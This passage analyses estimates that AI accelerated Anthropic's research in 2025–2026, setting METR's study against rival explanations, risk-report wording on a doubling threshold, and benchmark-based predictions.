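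A simpler explanation is that Anthropic built one unusually good model. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well. A forecast would count such a jump only once. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could fit a jump with no lasting change, but argues that the newer unreleased ones rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

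Another rival explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. In a comment written after METR's study and posted on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points to an earlier acceleration in similar data. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. The blogger attributes that speedup to OpenAI's models and sees none in Anthropic's until late 2025, when Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speedup, because agents were then too weak to help much. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year or more later.

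If so, each company doubled its own speed once and the leader changed, rather than the frontier of AI doubling its speed twice. Revenue shows a similar effect. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total grew faster largely because Anthropic's share of it rose.

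The catching-up account fits the public data at least as well as METR's. It is also compatible with part of METR's view, since METR thinks factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025. Anthropic likewise attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research. The two accounts differ over why the fast pace continued through 2026. METR credits AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for doing so.

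Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI sped up the researchers but argues that METR gives it too much credit. Once AI lets people produce more ideas, a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but computing power for experiments is a separate input. In Greenblatt's formula, labour contributes 55% of the combined gain (measured in logarithms) if labour and experimental computing power rise by the same factor. Multiplying the 80% by 55% would give AI itself a share of about 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half.

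This argument assumes that Anthropic bought what it had reason to buy. It also leaves unclear what counts as a speedup from AI, because a company that buys GPUs to keep up with its AI has arguably sped up because of AI. Whether the speedup is credited to AI or to the added GPUs matters most for policy. If the extra experiments account for much of the speedup, then limits on computing power for research would slow AI development, as Tadepalli concludes.

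### Two risk reports and a threshold

METR also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development as very low. METR agreed based on later evidence, including its own evaluations, but would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration well before full automation. METR estimates that roughly this happened over the following months.

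METR could compare the public version of the August report with a private one. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, as Brinsa describes it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

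That threshold is AI doubling the pace of progress. An estimate with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the company had reached 2, so the wording chosen in August mattered more than any measurement. In early November, Anthropic stated in a share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra argued from METR's study that it already had. Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended version of the document on November 10. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows this, since an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one.

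### What the task scores had predicted

People who followed the scores closely mostly expected less than METR found. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. So large a speed-up by November also looked very unlikely under the AI Futures Project's August model. Anthropic gave the nearest estimate, just below two, in the private version of its August risk report. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's study, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

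Scores on individual tasks would hardly have been enough to predict the size of the overall speedup. On Anthropic's test of speeding up a training script, the average result rose from 16 times the starting speed with Claude Opus 4.5 to 70 times with Claude Mythos 5, while the company's overall pace of development roughly doubled. Predicting that doubling from the test results would also require knowing how much of the work such scripts represent and how short of GPUs the researchers are.

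The trend in time horizons came closer. Its doubling time fell from about seven months in METR's first version to 3.6 months in the latest, which would also be an acceleration by a factor of about 1.9. But the two versions used different tasks, and the comparison isn't independent of METR's study. AECI is an index of benchmark results, mostly on tasks with clear answers. METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models are getting better at that kind of task, and it considers the link to wider abilities uncertain. If AI has mainly helped Anthropic improve what benchmarks measure, the index would overstate the acceleration of AI progress in general.

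The sceptics' evidence was no better as a guide to the pace. Agents failed to match a published technique on InnovationEval and had both of their shadow-evaluation papers rejected, which suggested that they were far from replacing researchers. METR's findings also indicate that agents have not replaced researchers. Yet if METR's estimate is right, development sped up a great deal, because an agent that completes most of a task is very useful to a person who can do the rest. Most AI R&D tasks test agents working alone, so they don't measure this benefit. One of the few tests of people and agents working together is METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script, in which a newer model cut people's work from eight hours to 4.4.
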